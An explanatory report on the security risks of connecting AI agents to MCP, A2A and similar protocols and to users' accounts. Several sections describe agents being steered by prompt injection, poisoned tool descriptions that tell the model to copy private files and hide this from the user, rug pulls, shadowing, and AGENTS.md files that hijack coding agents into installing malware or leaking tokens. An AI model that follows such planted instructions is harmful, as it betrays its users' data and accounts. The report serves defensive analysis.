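# Security risks of connecting AI agents to many protocols and to users' logged-in accounts

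## Agent protocols, credentials and prompt injection: the basics

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Besides producing text, as a chatbot does, it can search a mailbox, edit a file, book a flight or fill in a form on a website. To do this, it needs a connection to other software and permission to act there. Agent protocols are published standards for connecting agents to tools, websites, payment systems or other agents. Permission usually comes from the user as credentials, such as passwords, tokens and cookies, which online services use to recognise account holders.

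The security problem comes from combining outside text with a user's permissions. A language model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an outsider who can put text where an agent will read it may be able to steer the agent. The agent then acts with its user's permissions, which the outsider never had. Each protocol a user adds brings in more outside text and usually more permissions.

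The two protocols that matter most for this report are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A2A, which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent find another and give it tasks.

### One request, step by step

In MCP, the host is the application the user deals with, such as a chat program or a code editor. A tool server ("MCP server" in the standard) is a program that offers tools to an agent. According to the official Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the host creates a separate client, a small connecting component, for each tool server. The server may run on the user's computer or on a company's machines elsewhere.

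Suppose a user has connected an assistant to an email account and a calendar, and asks it to find the plumber's invoice and add its due date to the calendar.

1. The host asks each tool server what it offers, often before the user has typed anything. Each server returns its tool definitions. A definition contains the tool's name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and the parameters it accepts. The host merges the lists from all servers into one catalogue and makes it available in the model's context, which is the text that the model receives as input.
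2. The model reads the user's request together with the tool definitions. It then produces a short structured piece of text that names a tool, here a mail search, and fills in the parameters.
3. The host intercepts that text and sends the call to the right tool server. Some hosts first ask the user to confirm.
4. The tool server contacts the mail provider and presents a credential that the user granted earlier. The provider checks the credential and returns the matching messages.
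5. The tool server passes the messages to the host, which adds them to the model's context. The model finds the due date and names another tool, one that creates calendar entries. The cycle goes on until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

A short request can set off many such rounds. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of a travel assistant. The user types a few words and sees only the finished itinerary. In between, the assistant works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles the itinerary.

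By the last round of the invoice request, at least four parties have written part of the model's context. The host's developer wrote the standing instructions, the user wrote the request, the makers of the tool servers wrote the tool definitions, and the plumber and anyone else whose message matched the search wrote the mail. The share that comes from tool servers is growing. In November 2026 Anthropic began letting servers send its Claude models "skills", which are written guidance for longer tasks. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) explains that the guidance updates with the server and that users have nothing separate to install. An attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in a tool definition, which is known as tool poisoning.

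MCP standardizes the exchange of messages but leaves each host application to decide how to use the model, manage its context and treat these different authors. Two hosts can connect to the same tool server, and one may request the user's approval before every call while the other never does.

The permissions also pass between several parties. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists those that a typical deployment may involve: a user, a host, one or more clients and tool servers, one or more authorization servers (which issue credentials), and the databases or online services behind them. Different organisations may run the various components.

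### Why a shared protocol spread so quickly

Before there was a standard, developers wrote a custom connector for each pair of AI application and service, so connecting N applications to M services took N × M connectors. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of N + M. For ten applications and 200 services, the count drops from 2,000 to 210. For two applications and two services it stays at four, so the saving depends on having many of both.

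The standard also gives newcomers more reason to join. The maker of the 201st service can write one tool server that every compatible application can use, instead of writing ten connectors or persuading ten companies to write them. Each new server makes the protocol more useful to applications, and as more applications adopt it, more services have reason to join. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both competitors of Anthropic, adopted MCP in early 2025, within months of its release.

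A shared protocol also helps attackers. A malicious tool server can reach the users of every host that will connect to it, whereas a malicious connector for one application used to reach only that application's users.

MCP's lead maintainers published the most recent adoption figures in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). The protocol's software development kits had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Of the 5 billion downloads since launch, more than 4.5 billion came in the past year. Downloads are a loose measure because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but actual use has also grown. MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users more than doubled in August 2026 and reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged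 as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), though readers can't tell from that ratio how small the January base was.

Counts of tool servers vary widely by directory. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 in the company's own directory in July 2026. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the commercial tracking site AgentMarketIndex, showed 78,140 listings on December 5, 2026, most of them from the official public registry. The site could measure installs for only 24,806 of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of the measured installs. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a handful of tool servers have very many users, while many others have few users to notice if something were wrong.

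A2A applies the same idea to agents that work with other agents. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) recounts that before A2A, developers had to write new integration code for every pairing of agents built on different frameworks. Now an agent can publish an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to contact it, and other agents can read the card and hand over tasks. Unlike a tool server, which performs the specific function that the host calls, a remote agent has its own model and tools, and it keeps its reasoning hidden from the agent that gave it the task.

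More than 50 companies backed A2A at its launch in April 2025. Google counted more than 100 when it transferred the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, that June. A2A had over 150 supporting organisations when it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that has housed MCP since December 2025, in August 2026. These counts of supporters do not measure how much work agents delegate over A2A.

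Other protocols cover narrower ground. Three of them share the abbreviation ACP, so their full names are safer:

- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets an agent complete a purchase from a merchant.
- The Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, gives merchants and banks signed evidence of what a user authorised an agent to buy.
- WebMCP is a proposed browser standard by which a website can offer its own functions as tools to an agent in the visitor's browser.
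- The Agent Client Protocol, from the makers of the Zed editor, connects code editors to coding agents.
- The Agent Communication Protocol, which IBM's BeeAI project introduced, links agents to one another; Caballar and Stryker, in *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, describe it as similar to A2A, and its developers have since merged their work into A2A.

### Instructions and data in one stream

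Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. Indirect injection is the main concern for connected agents because an attacker doesn't need access to the agent and can simply write something it will later read. The NSA lists the problem among the known risks of MCP, where a downstream model may treat a tool's output as a prompt instead of passive content.

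SQL injection is an older, similar weakness, and comparing the two shows why prompt injection is harder to deal with. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data field early, and the database then reads the rest of the input as part of the command.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder where the visitor's input belongs. The database determines the command's structure from that template and treats the input only as a value, whatever characters it contains. This works because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets the database identify exactly where code ends and data begins, and enforce that boundary on every query.

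A language model has no such step. The host joins the standing instructions, tool definitions, user's request and tool results into one sequence, and the model runs the same computation over all of it. Developers label the parts by origin and train models to give little weight to commands in tool results. But the labels are part of the same input, and training makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction without ruling it out, so a model that ignores one wording may follow another.

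The boundary between instructions and data is even harder to draw because users often want agents to act on requests in the text they read. A user who tells an agent to deal with a landlord's letter wants it to act on what the landlord asks. An agent handling an invoice is supposed to use the deadline and bank account number in it. A filter that removed everything that looked like an instruction would also remove much of what the user wanted the agent to read. Which instructions are legitimate depends on what the user meant, and no grammar defines that. Whether the weakness can be removed entirely remains disputed.

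### Whose authority the agent uses

The agent's permissions limit how much harm a successful injection can do. The mail account in the earlier example shows the two common ways an agent gets those permissions.

When the user opens the mail site in a browser and enters a password, the site sends back a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and attaches to each later request to that site. As long as the site accepts the cookie, the browser has an authenticated session, meaning that the site treats its requests as coming from the logged-in user. The session lasts until the user logs out or the site ends it. An agent that operates this browser uses the same session, so it can generally do whatever the user could do on the site, from reading old messages to changing the forwarding address.

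A tool server normally uses an access token instead, a string that lets its holder act on an account within set limits, called scopes. The mail provider shows the user a consent page listing the permissions the application wants, and issues a token if the user agrees. A token with only a reading scope lets the assistant search the mailbox but not send or delete anything. Applications usually obtain tokens through OAuth, an industry standard that the Model Context Protocol documentation recommends for this purpose. With OAuth, the user doesn't have to give the assistant a password.

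Scopes help only if someone sets them narrowly. The NSA paper cites the tool server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The user grants blanket access, and the tools may then be able to read and write in both private and public repositories. Tokens can also leak, and MCP relies on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The NSA found that, as of May 2026, authorization in MCP was optional and the core specification did not require tokens to expire or rotate. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, a July revision tightened other parts of the authorization process.

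An attacker who uses prompt injection does not need to steal the token. Suppose a stranger who knows only the user's email address sends an email containing text meant for the agent, and the search for the plumber's invoice also returns that email. If the model treats the text as an instruction and the token includes a sending scope, the agent can forward private messages to the stranger. The mail provider receives a valid token and a permitted request, so it has no reason to refuse.

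Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to change those records told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

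Hardy's compiler received the file name from an identifiable user, so it could have been designed to check that user's rights before writing to the file. Such a check is difficult with agents. An MCP tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments and some details about the client software, but these standard fields don't record whether the user's request or a stranger's email led the model to make the call.

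A narrower scope would have stopped the forwarding, since a token that can only read mail cannot send it. But the model could still have followed the stranger's text, and the agent might have had another way to get the messages out, such as a tool from a different server that posts to a website. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote that users of the protocol routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk comes from the session as a whole and not from any single server. A mail reader and a web-posting tool may each pass a security review and still be dangerous when one agent can use both.

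## Listing what an agent can read, reach and change

The risk comes from the session as a whole, so reviewing tools one at a time will miss some of it. The first task is therefore to make an inventory of every connection, with a row for each tool server, logged-in browser session, remote agent and built-in feature such as web search. Each row should record the answers to four questions.

- Who can write text that reaches the model through this connection? For a mailbox, that is anyone who has the address, not only people the user knows.
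- What private data does it open? Some data leads to more. A mailbox receives password-reset links, so an agent that can read it may be able to get into other accounts.
- What can it send or change? Loading a web page counts as sending, because the address that the agent requests can contain data.
- Whose credential does it use, and what does that credential allow? A token may permit more than the current tools do, and a shared company account may open files that the person instructing the agent has no right to see.

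The inventory below covers a hypothetical assistant with four connections. It leaves out tool definitions, on the assumption that the user trusts whoever runs the tool servers.

| Connection | Who can write text the model reads | Private data | What it can send or change | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, read-only | Anyone with the address | Messages, reset links | Nothing | User's token, reading scope |
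| Shared folder, read-only | Colleagues and outside collaborators | Contracts, drafts | Nothing | User's token, reading scope |
| Web page reader | Anyone who runs a website | None | Requests to any web address | None |
| Calendar, create-only | No outsider | None | Invitations to any email address | User's token, writing scope |

The assistant as a whole can leak a contract, even though no single connection listed both holds private data and can send anything. The model can carry text from any connection to any other, so it can read a contract in the mailbox or the folder and send it out through the web reader or the calendar.

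### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gave a name to the combination of exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow instructions in an attacker's text, retrieve private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

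Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection", listed 17 cases since April 2023 in which researchers had reported such attacks on working products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A company can do that when it controls the whole product, but no vendor can block every route when users mix tools from different makers. Willison advises those users to avoid the combination altogether.

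A single connector can also supply all three parts. Willison's example is GitHub's tool server, which could access private repositories, read public issues (reports that anyone can file) and create pull requests (proposed code changes that outsiders may be able to see).

Counting makes the effect of each added connection easier to see. A path for data theft needs one untrusted source, one private store and one outbound channel, so the number of possible paths is the product of the three counts. The invented assistant has three untrusted sources (mailbox, folder, web), two private stores (mailbox, folder) and two outbound channels (web, calendar):

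3 × 2 × 2 = 12

On one of the 12 paths, a stranger's email leads the agent to read a contract in the shared folder and then open a web address that contains the contract's text.

Now suppose the user connects the team's chat. Guests can post in some channels, the agent can read private conversations, and it can write messages that guests will see. The chat is therefore a source, a store and a channel at once, and each count goes up by one:

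4 × 3 × 3 = 36

Adding the chat connection tripled the number of paths, from 12 to 36. One of the 24 new paths uses only the chat, and the other 23 combine it with existing connections. A connector that added only another untrusted source would have brought the total to 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.

The same arithmetic applies when the user removes connections. If the user drops the web reader from the original assistant, two sources, two stores and one channel remain, which makes four paths. If the calendar also stops inviting people from outside the company, no outbound channel remains, so there are no paths. Splitting connections between agents also reduces the number of paths. If the chat has its own agent, the two agents have 12 + 1 = 13 paths in total instead of 36, provided that neither reads what the other writes.

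The count doesn't measure how likely an attack is. An assistant with 36 paths is not three times as likely to suffer an attack as one with 12, because the paths aren't independent. A model that resists planted instructions in email may well resist them in chat messages. Attackers also need only one path, and they will prefer a mailbox that anyone can send to over a folder that five colleagues can edit. The count also doesn't measure how much harm a path could do, since a lunch menu and a payroll file each count as one private store.

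It also covers only data theft. An agent with no outbound channel can still delete files or pay a false invoice if someone plants instructions in text it reads, so the inventory records what a connection can change as well as what it can send. The later "Rule of Two" for agents treats changing and sending as a single category.

### The NSA's concerns and recommendations

The NSA's May 2026 guidance on MCP covers much more than data theft. It lists eight concerns, drawn from the protocol's design and from reported problems, and several are about who is allowed to do what. Many deployments have no authentication, and those that have it often don't distinguish between permission to read and permission to delete. Weak token handling lets an attacker reuse someone else's session. A server the user has already approved can often change what it does, or which data it uses, without asking again.

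MCP programs may accept structured data without strict checks, which lets hidden instructions or code through, and different implementations can interpret the same context differently. The NSA also warns about hasty deployment. For example, someone might set up a simple weather server and later use it to handle sensitive data about the people or assets at a location. The last two concerns are missing logs and attacks that exhaust a server with floods of requests or needlessly complex tasks.

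The agency makes nine recommendations:

1. Choose maintained projects. The MCP project has archived many popular servers that nobody actively maintains any more.
2. Separate tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, prefer local servers for private data, and send outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only listed destinations.
3. Check the parameters of every tool call against a defined format and expected range.
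4. Run tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment that denies them files and networks they don't need.
5. Sign messages and give them expiry times, so that nobody can alter or replay them unnoticed.
6. Treat the output of every tool as untrusted input to the next step.
7. Log each call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.
8. Keep an inventory of agents and tools with their versions, patch history and known problems, and follow vulnerability notices.
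9. Scan the organisation's own networks for unprotected or unauthorised MCP servers.

The second recommendation removes the most paths. Separation keeps public web content away from private stores, and the outgoing filter works even when the model has followed an attacker's instructions. Signing is harder to adopt because MCP doesn't include it and both ends of a connection have to add it. An organisation can arrange this for servers it runs itself, but seldom for a vendor's.

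The NSA does not rank these measures or estimate how much each would help. Its inventory also has a different purpose from the four questions above. A security team can use version numbers and patch history to identify which machines need attention when someone discloses a flaw, but not which connections are dangerous together. An organisation needs both kinds of information in the same list.

### Two ways of classifying the threats

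A published list of attack types is useful for checking whether an inventory has missed something. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) sorts 23 types by attack surface, meaning the place where the attack enters.

| Surface | Attack types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 7 | Hidden instructions in a tool description |
| Transport (the channel between client and server) | 4 | An attacker resends an old message to repeat an action |
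| Server | 6 | An attacker claims the package name of an abandoned server |
| Composition (several servers, tools or agents together) | 6 | A file reader and an email sender leak a file between them |

The list combines attacks from 12 papers on MCP security and four surveys of agent security, grouped by theme with overlaps merged. It therefore reflects what researchers had published by early 2026, which may differ from what attackers do most. The composition surface is the most useful part for an inventory, because a reviewer who looks at one connection at a time could miss all six attacks in it.

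Acharya and Gupta also compared 12 existing defences and found that none covered more than 34% of the attack types. They estimate that their own proposed design would cover 91%, or 21 of the 23. But they haven't built it, and the percentages give every attack type equal weight. They describe their treatment of MCP combined with other protocols as preliminary, and none of the 23 types is about an agent working in a browser where the user is logged in.

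*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less common protocols. Agents use Agora to negotiate how they will communicate, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) to find each other and prove their identity cryptographically. The researchers chose 12 weaknesses, four each from the set-up, operation and updating stages. For every protocol, they rated the likelihood and impact of each weakness from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings, treating scores of 6 and 9 as high risk.

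The team rated MCP and Agora high-risk in both operation and updating. A2A was in the middle, mainly because its tokens limit how far an attacker can spread. ANP did best at set-up, where its cryptographic identities make impersonation difficult. The team had few real deployments and little incident data, so it based the ratings on specifications and its own judgment, and another team might rate the protocols differently.

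Anbiaee and colleagues tested one weakness, and only in MCP. They connected a client to a legitimate server and an attacker's server that both offered a payment tool with the same name. When the client took the first match, the attacker's server received all 100 calls if it was listed first and none if it was listed second. When the two descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, the attacker's server received 52 of 100 calls. These results follow almost directly from the selection rules the researchers gave their test client. They show that MCP allows a client to call the wrong server's tool, but not how often commercial hosts do so. An inventory should therefore record which server provides each tool and flag duplicate names.

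The 12 weaknesses don't include prompt injection through ordinary content, such as a stranger's email, so a protocol's good rating is not evidence that it resists this attack. Acharya and Gupta include the attack, so their surfaces are the better checklist for a first inventory. The life cycle used by Anbiaee and colleagues is a reminder to repeat the check after each update.

### How inventories become wrong

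Local tool servers are easy to forget. A host typically starts one as a program on the user's own computer and exchanges text with it directly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that such a server runs with the user's identity, has access to the user's files and can't be reached from other machines. Neither an internet scan nor the network scan that the NSA recommends can find it, so someone has to look through the settings of each host application on each computer.

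Other servers meant for local use accept network connections, sometimes by mistake. Backslash Security examined 7,000 servers in June 2025 and found hundreds open to anyone on the same local network (Muncaster, 2026, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*). A laptop running such a server is exposed whenever its owner joins a café's wifi.

Remote servers can disappear while the settings that point to them remain. Muncaster describes a September 2026 study in which Ox Security analysed 15,465 listings from three public registries. More than 2% of the 5,095 hostnames (the names in the servers' web addresses) no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. Whoever buys one can run a new server at an address that old settings still point to. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that Ox also found that the marketplaces did no vetting and that some servers ran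 through consumer tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. These figures describe listings, and many of the servers may have few or no users.

Tools can also change after the user has listed them. MCP lets a server add or change tools while it is running, and a server's skills can change then too, so a row that was correct at installation may be wrong a week later.

Standing approvals make such changes more dangerous. In a test that Muncaster describes, Ox Security connected a malicious server to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested a file of a type programmers use to store passwords and keys, and received it without the user being prompted again. Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented. The inventory should therefore list standing approvals, and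 users should cancel any they no longer need.

An agent can reach some accounts indirectly, through a tool server. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 81 of them connected to other services. The agent presents one credential to such a server, which then uses another to reach, for example, the user's GitHub account. An inventory that lists only the tool server omits the account an attacker would want most.

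MCP features can also come as part of a larger product. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, gives the example of Langflow, an open-source program for building AI workflows. In October 2026 IBM disclosed that Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default, gave full administrator access to anyone who sent it a request. A team that had installed Langflow to design workflows might not have thought to list it among its agent connections.

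Automated scanners can find some of these problems, but their risk scores are a poor substitute for answers to the four questions. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) compares two results for largely the same population of servers. In a July 2026 study of 64,611 servers, existing scanners flagged 96.89% as risky, and the researchers judged those signals unreliable. Schipper's scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Because the results differ so much, the scores can help reviewers choose which server to examine first, but not determine whether it is safe to connect.

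### How many servers are open to the internet

If a forgotten server is reachable from the internet and requires no login, anyone who finds it can call its tools directly, without using prompt injection.

Several groups have counted such servers, using different methods. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* gave an early count for the security company Knostic in July 2025. Censys, which continuously scans the internet, published the most detailed breakdown in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Zhou and colleagues took candidates from two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed which were live MCP servers. Padilla combined 11 sources in July 2026. The newest figure, from Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, covers the remote servers in a single directory.

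| Source | Date | Servers | Share open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | July 2025 | 1,862 | All of the 119 checked |
| Censys | April 28, 2026 | 12,520 | All, since the scan could list only open ones |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 over four scans | 106 of 464 in one scan |
| Aleinikov | December 2026 | 8,774 in one directory | 53% |

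The totals don't form a trend. Censys had more than 21,000 servers in its data by May 6, but it had started looking for them only on April 24, so part of that rise comes from finding servers that already existed. The set of servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 were gone three days later.

The percentages need similar care. Padilla's headline figure is that 91.8% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth, but that includes servers protected by other kinds of key, and he had already excluded those that refused his first connection without a login. The 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues is a better guide to how many live remote servers have no protection, because they counted both open and protected servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of a broader group of 14,353 servers, found that nearly one in ten had settings that could leave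 them exposed on a network without authentication. Correcting for false alarms lowers the estimate to 6.8%.

Open access is sometimes intentional and harmless, as with a public weather service, so what a server offers matters as much as whether it requires a login. Censys sorted the servers by the names of their tools and found 1,056 that offered direct access to databases, 687 that offered control of the computer they ran on, such as running commands, and 145 that offered tools for email and other messages. Censys did not run any of the tools, and some of the servers may be demonstrations or decoys. One appeared to offer a company's production passwords and keys, but Censys judged that it was most likely a trap for attackers.

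Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one belonged to a customer-management system and let anyone who connected access more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use but had failed to add a login. An organisation can look for mistakes like this by searching scan databases for its own network addresses, but it must still check each computer for local servers.

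## Checking tool definitions and instruction files

The inventory for the hypothetical assistant with 12 paths for data theft left out tool definitions because its user trusted whoever ran the tool servers. Without that trust, each definition is also outside text. Definitions enter the model's context in every session, even when the request has nothing to do with the tool. Coding agents also read instruction files, where developers describe how an agent should work on a project. Users need to check both kinds of text before they connect an agent, and again whenever the text changes.

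### Harm without a tool call

Hosts that ask for approval usually do so when the model is about to call a tool, after it has read every definition in the catalogue. *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, explains how this defeats two of MCP's protections. Approval before each call should mean that a tool can do harm only when it runs, but a definition can change the model's behaviour before any tool runs. Separate connections should stop one server from interfering with another, but a malicious server can get around this if its text gets the model to pass data and requests between them.

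Suppose an assistant has a calculator from an unknown developer and a file manager from a trusted one. The calculator's definition contains an instruction to delete a certain folder before doing any other work. When the user asks for a summary of a report, the model follows that instruction and uses the file manager to delete the folder. The calculator never runs, so the log contains only calls to the file manager, and an investigator who looks for calls to the calculator will find none.

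### Hidden instructions, rug pulls, shadowing and name collisions

The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" on April 1, 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers whose products were susceptible. Researchers have since described several ways a tool definition can mislead an agent or its user.

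The simplest attack is to hide instructions in a tool's description. The model receives the whole description, while the user sees only the tool's name or a short summary. In an example that Willison adapted from Invariant, a tool for adding two numbers had a third parameter for a note. The tool's description contained instructions to read a private file, copy its contents into the note and not mention this to the user. The user would get a correct sum while the tool sent the file to an attacker.

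Such instructions can also depend on a trigger. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a definition that has no visible effect until the user types a common phrase, such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation up to that point. A reviewer who tests the tool without typing the phrase will see nothing wrong.

In a rug pull, a server's operator changes a tool definition after the user has approved it. *MCP Tool Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes replacing a harmless tool with a malicious one. MCP makes this easy because it lets servers change their tools after approval.

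Shadowing means that one tool's text alters how the agent uses another tool. Invariant Labs' *mcp-injection-experiments* includes a test server whose text made an agent send every email to the attacker when it used an email tool from a different, trusted server. Reviewing the email tool would not have revealed the attack, because nobody had altered that tool.

A name collision occurs when two tools, servers or packages have the same or nearly identical names, and the user or the agent picks the wrong one. The impostor's text can be completely ordinary. The two payment tools in the test by Anbiaee and colleagues collided this way.

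Attackers can also register names that documentation refers to but nobody owns. Many websites publish a file called llms.txt to guide language models through their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found references to unclaimed names in these files on 120 domains. An agent that follows outdated documentation could install malware from whoever registers such a name.

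### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 7, 2025) described an attack that combined a rug pull with shadowing. In its scenario, a user's agent was connected to a legitimate WhatsApp server, which could read and send messages, and to an attacker's server.

1. The attacker's server first offered a harmless tool, and the user approved it.
2. On a later start, the server returned a different description for the same tool. The new text contained instructions about how to use the WhatsApp tools.
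3. When the user next asked the agent to do something with WhatsApp, the model read the message history through the trusted server and sent it to the attacker through that same server.

WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the theft, because the agent read the messages after decryption, as the user does. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* attributes the theft to tool poisoning combined with unrestricted network access. But a filter on outgoing traffic would have done little, because it would have had to allow WhatsApp traffic for the legitimate tool to work.

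The user had good reason to approve the WhatsApp server, because its code and definitions were sound and remained so. But the approval covered only that server, and the model's decisions depended on text from both servers. A confirmation prompt before each message was sent would have given the user another chance to notice the problem, if it showed the full message and recipient and the user read them.

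Invariant also demonstrated an attack with no malicious server. The blog post *WhatsApp MCP exploited* (2025) describes an attacker who only had to send the user a message containing instructions, which the agent read along with the user's other messages. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, and inspecting tool definitions would not catch it.

### Malicious packages and skills in public use

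In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a tool server on npm (the main public registry for JavaScript packages), was secretly copying its users' mail to an outside address. The package sent email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their applications, but Postmark hadn't published it. Fifteen versions had worked as promised before version 1.0.16 added the address as a blind-copy recipient of every message. An agent using the package to send invoices or password resets would have sent the attacker a copy of each.

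The case resembles both a name collision and a rug pull, but it involved no prompt injection. The model called the right tool with the right parameters, and the tool's code did something extra. Someone who read only the tool definitions in version 1.0.16 would have found nothing wrong. Koi put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week, but that is a poor estimate of the number of victims because not everyone who downloads a package uses it.

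Attacks through skills, which give agents written guidance, have been cruder. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, share skills through a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, Koi examined 2,857 ClawHub skills, judged 341 (about 12%) to be malicious, and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. Many posed as useful add-ons and listed as a prerequisite malware that stole passwords and other data.

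At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, so one campaign could easily fill a large part of the catalogue. The 12% therefore reflects how easy it was to publish more than how many of the skills people installed were malicious. OpenClaw later arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check uploaded skills.

### Instruction files for coding agents

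A file named AGENTS.md in a project folder typically tells coding agents which tools to use and how to run the tests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads it at the start of a session. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has read AGENTS.md since September 2026 if there is no CLAUDE.md in the same folder.

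These files matter for security because agents treat them as the developer's instructions. Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* describes a demonstration in the editor VS Code, which automatically adds AGENTS.md to its chats. A harmless-looking file led the agent to email internal data outside the organisation. In April 2026 NVIDIA described how a malicious package that a project depends on could write its own AGENTS.md and steer Codex. An attacker who controls such a package can already run code on the machine, so the file mainly extends the attack to whatever the agent does next.

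*Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an instruction file that Forever Security found in October 2026. The company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the user had started the agent. The file had not come with a project. Most of it looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, and the instruction was near the end.

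Nobody knows how the AGENTS.md file got into the Downloads folder, but Forever showed that a web page can save a file with that name there without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's test page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed only a download notification, while Brave asked first. The attack works only if someone also starts an agent in that folder, for example to sort its contents.

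Forever then reproduced the attack in an isolated virtual machine. The original file led Codex to add a tool server to its settings, and that server's start-up command installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session in any folder would also start the server. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. David notes that most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and that Forever ran the real package once.

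For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md that asked the agent to change a project setting so that requests meant for Anthropic went to a server the researchers controlled. The requests carried the user's access token, which Forever then used successfully on the real service. The server could also answer in place of the model and send commands for the agent to run.

Reports differ on how often this succeeded. KIberblick and David write that about half of the attempts changed the setting or leaked the token. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives that figure for the later stage, in which the researchers' server got commands to run. Both it and KIberblick say the attacker's code ran within the same session in about a fifth of attempts. Claude Code normally asks before making such a change and often refused, so users who approve everything automatically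 would lose part of that protection. The rates for Codex and Claude Code come from different files with different goals, so they can't be used to rank the two products.

Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, estimates that half of its customers run coding agents in the Downloads folder. These customers are companies, and a company may count if just one employee does this, so the share of individual users could be much smaller.

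OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research, but both advise users to start agents in the project's own folder. Forever wrote that neither company had anything to patch, since an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. Vendors have responded differently to related findings. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI hardened its repository workflows and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input after researchers used the file for a lasting injection in Codex. Antunovic, in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, describes a February 2026 report that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI remember a user's approval of a folder in all later sessions, even though the files in it may change. All three vendors closed that report without a fix.

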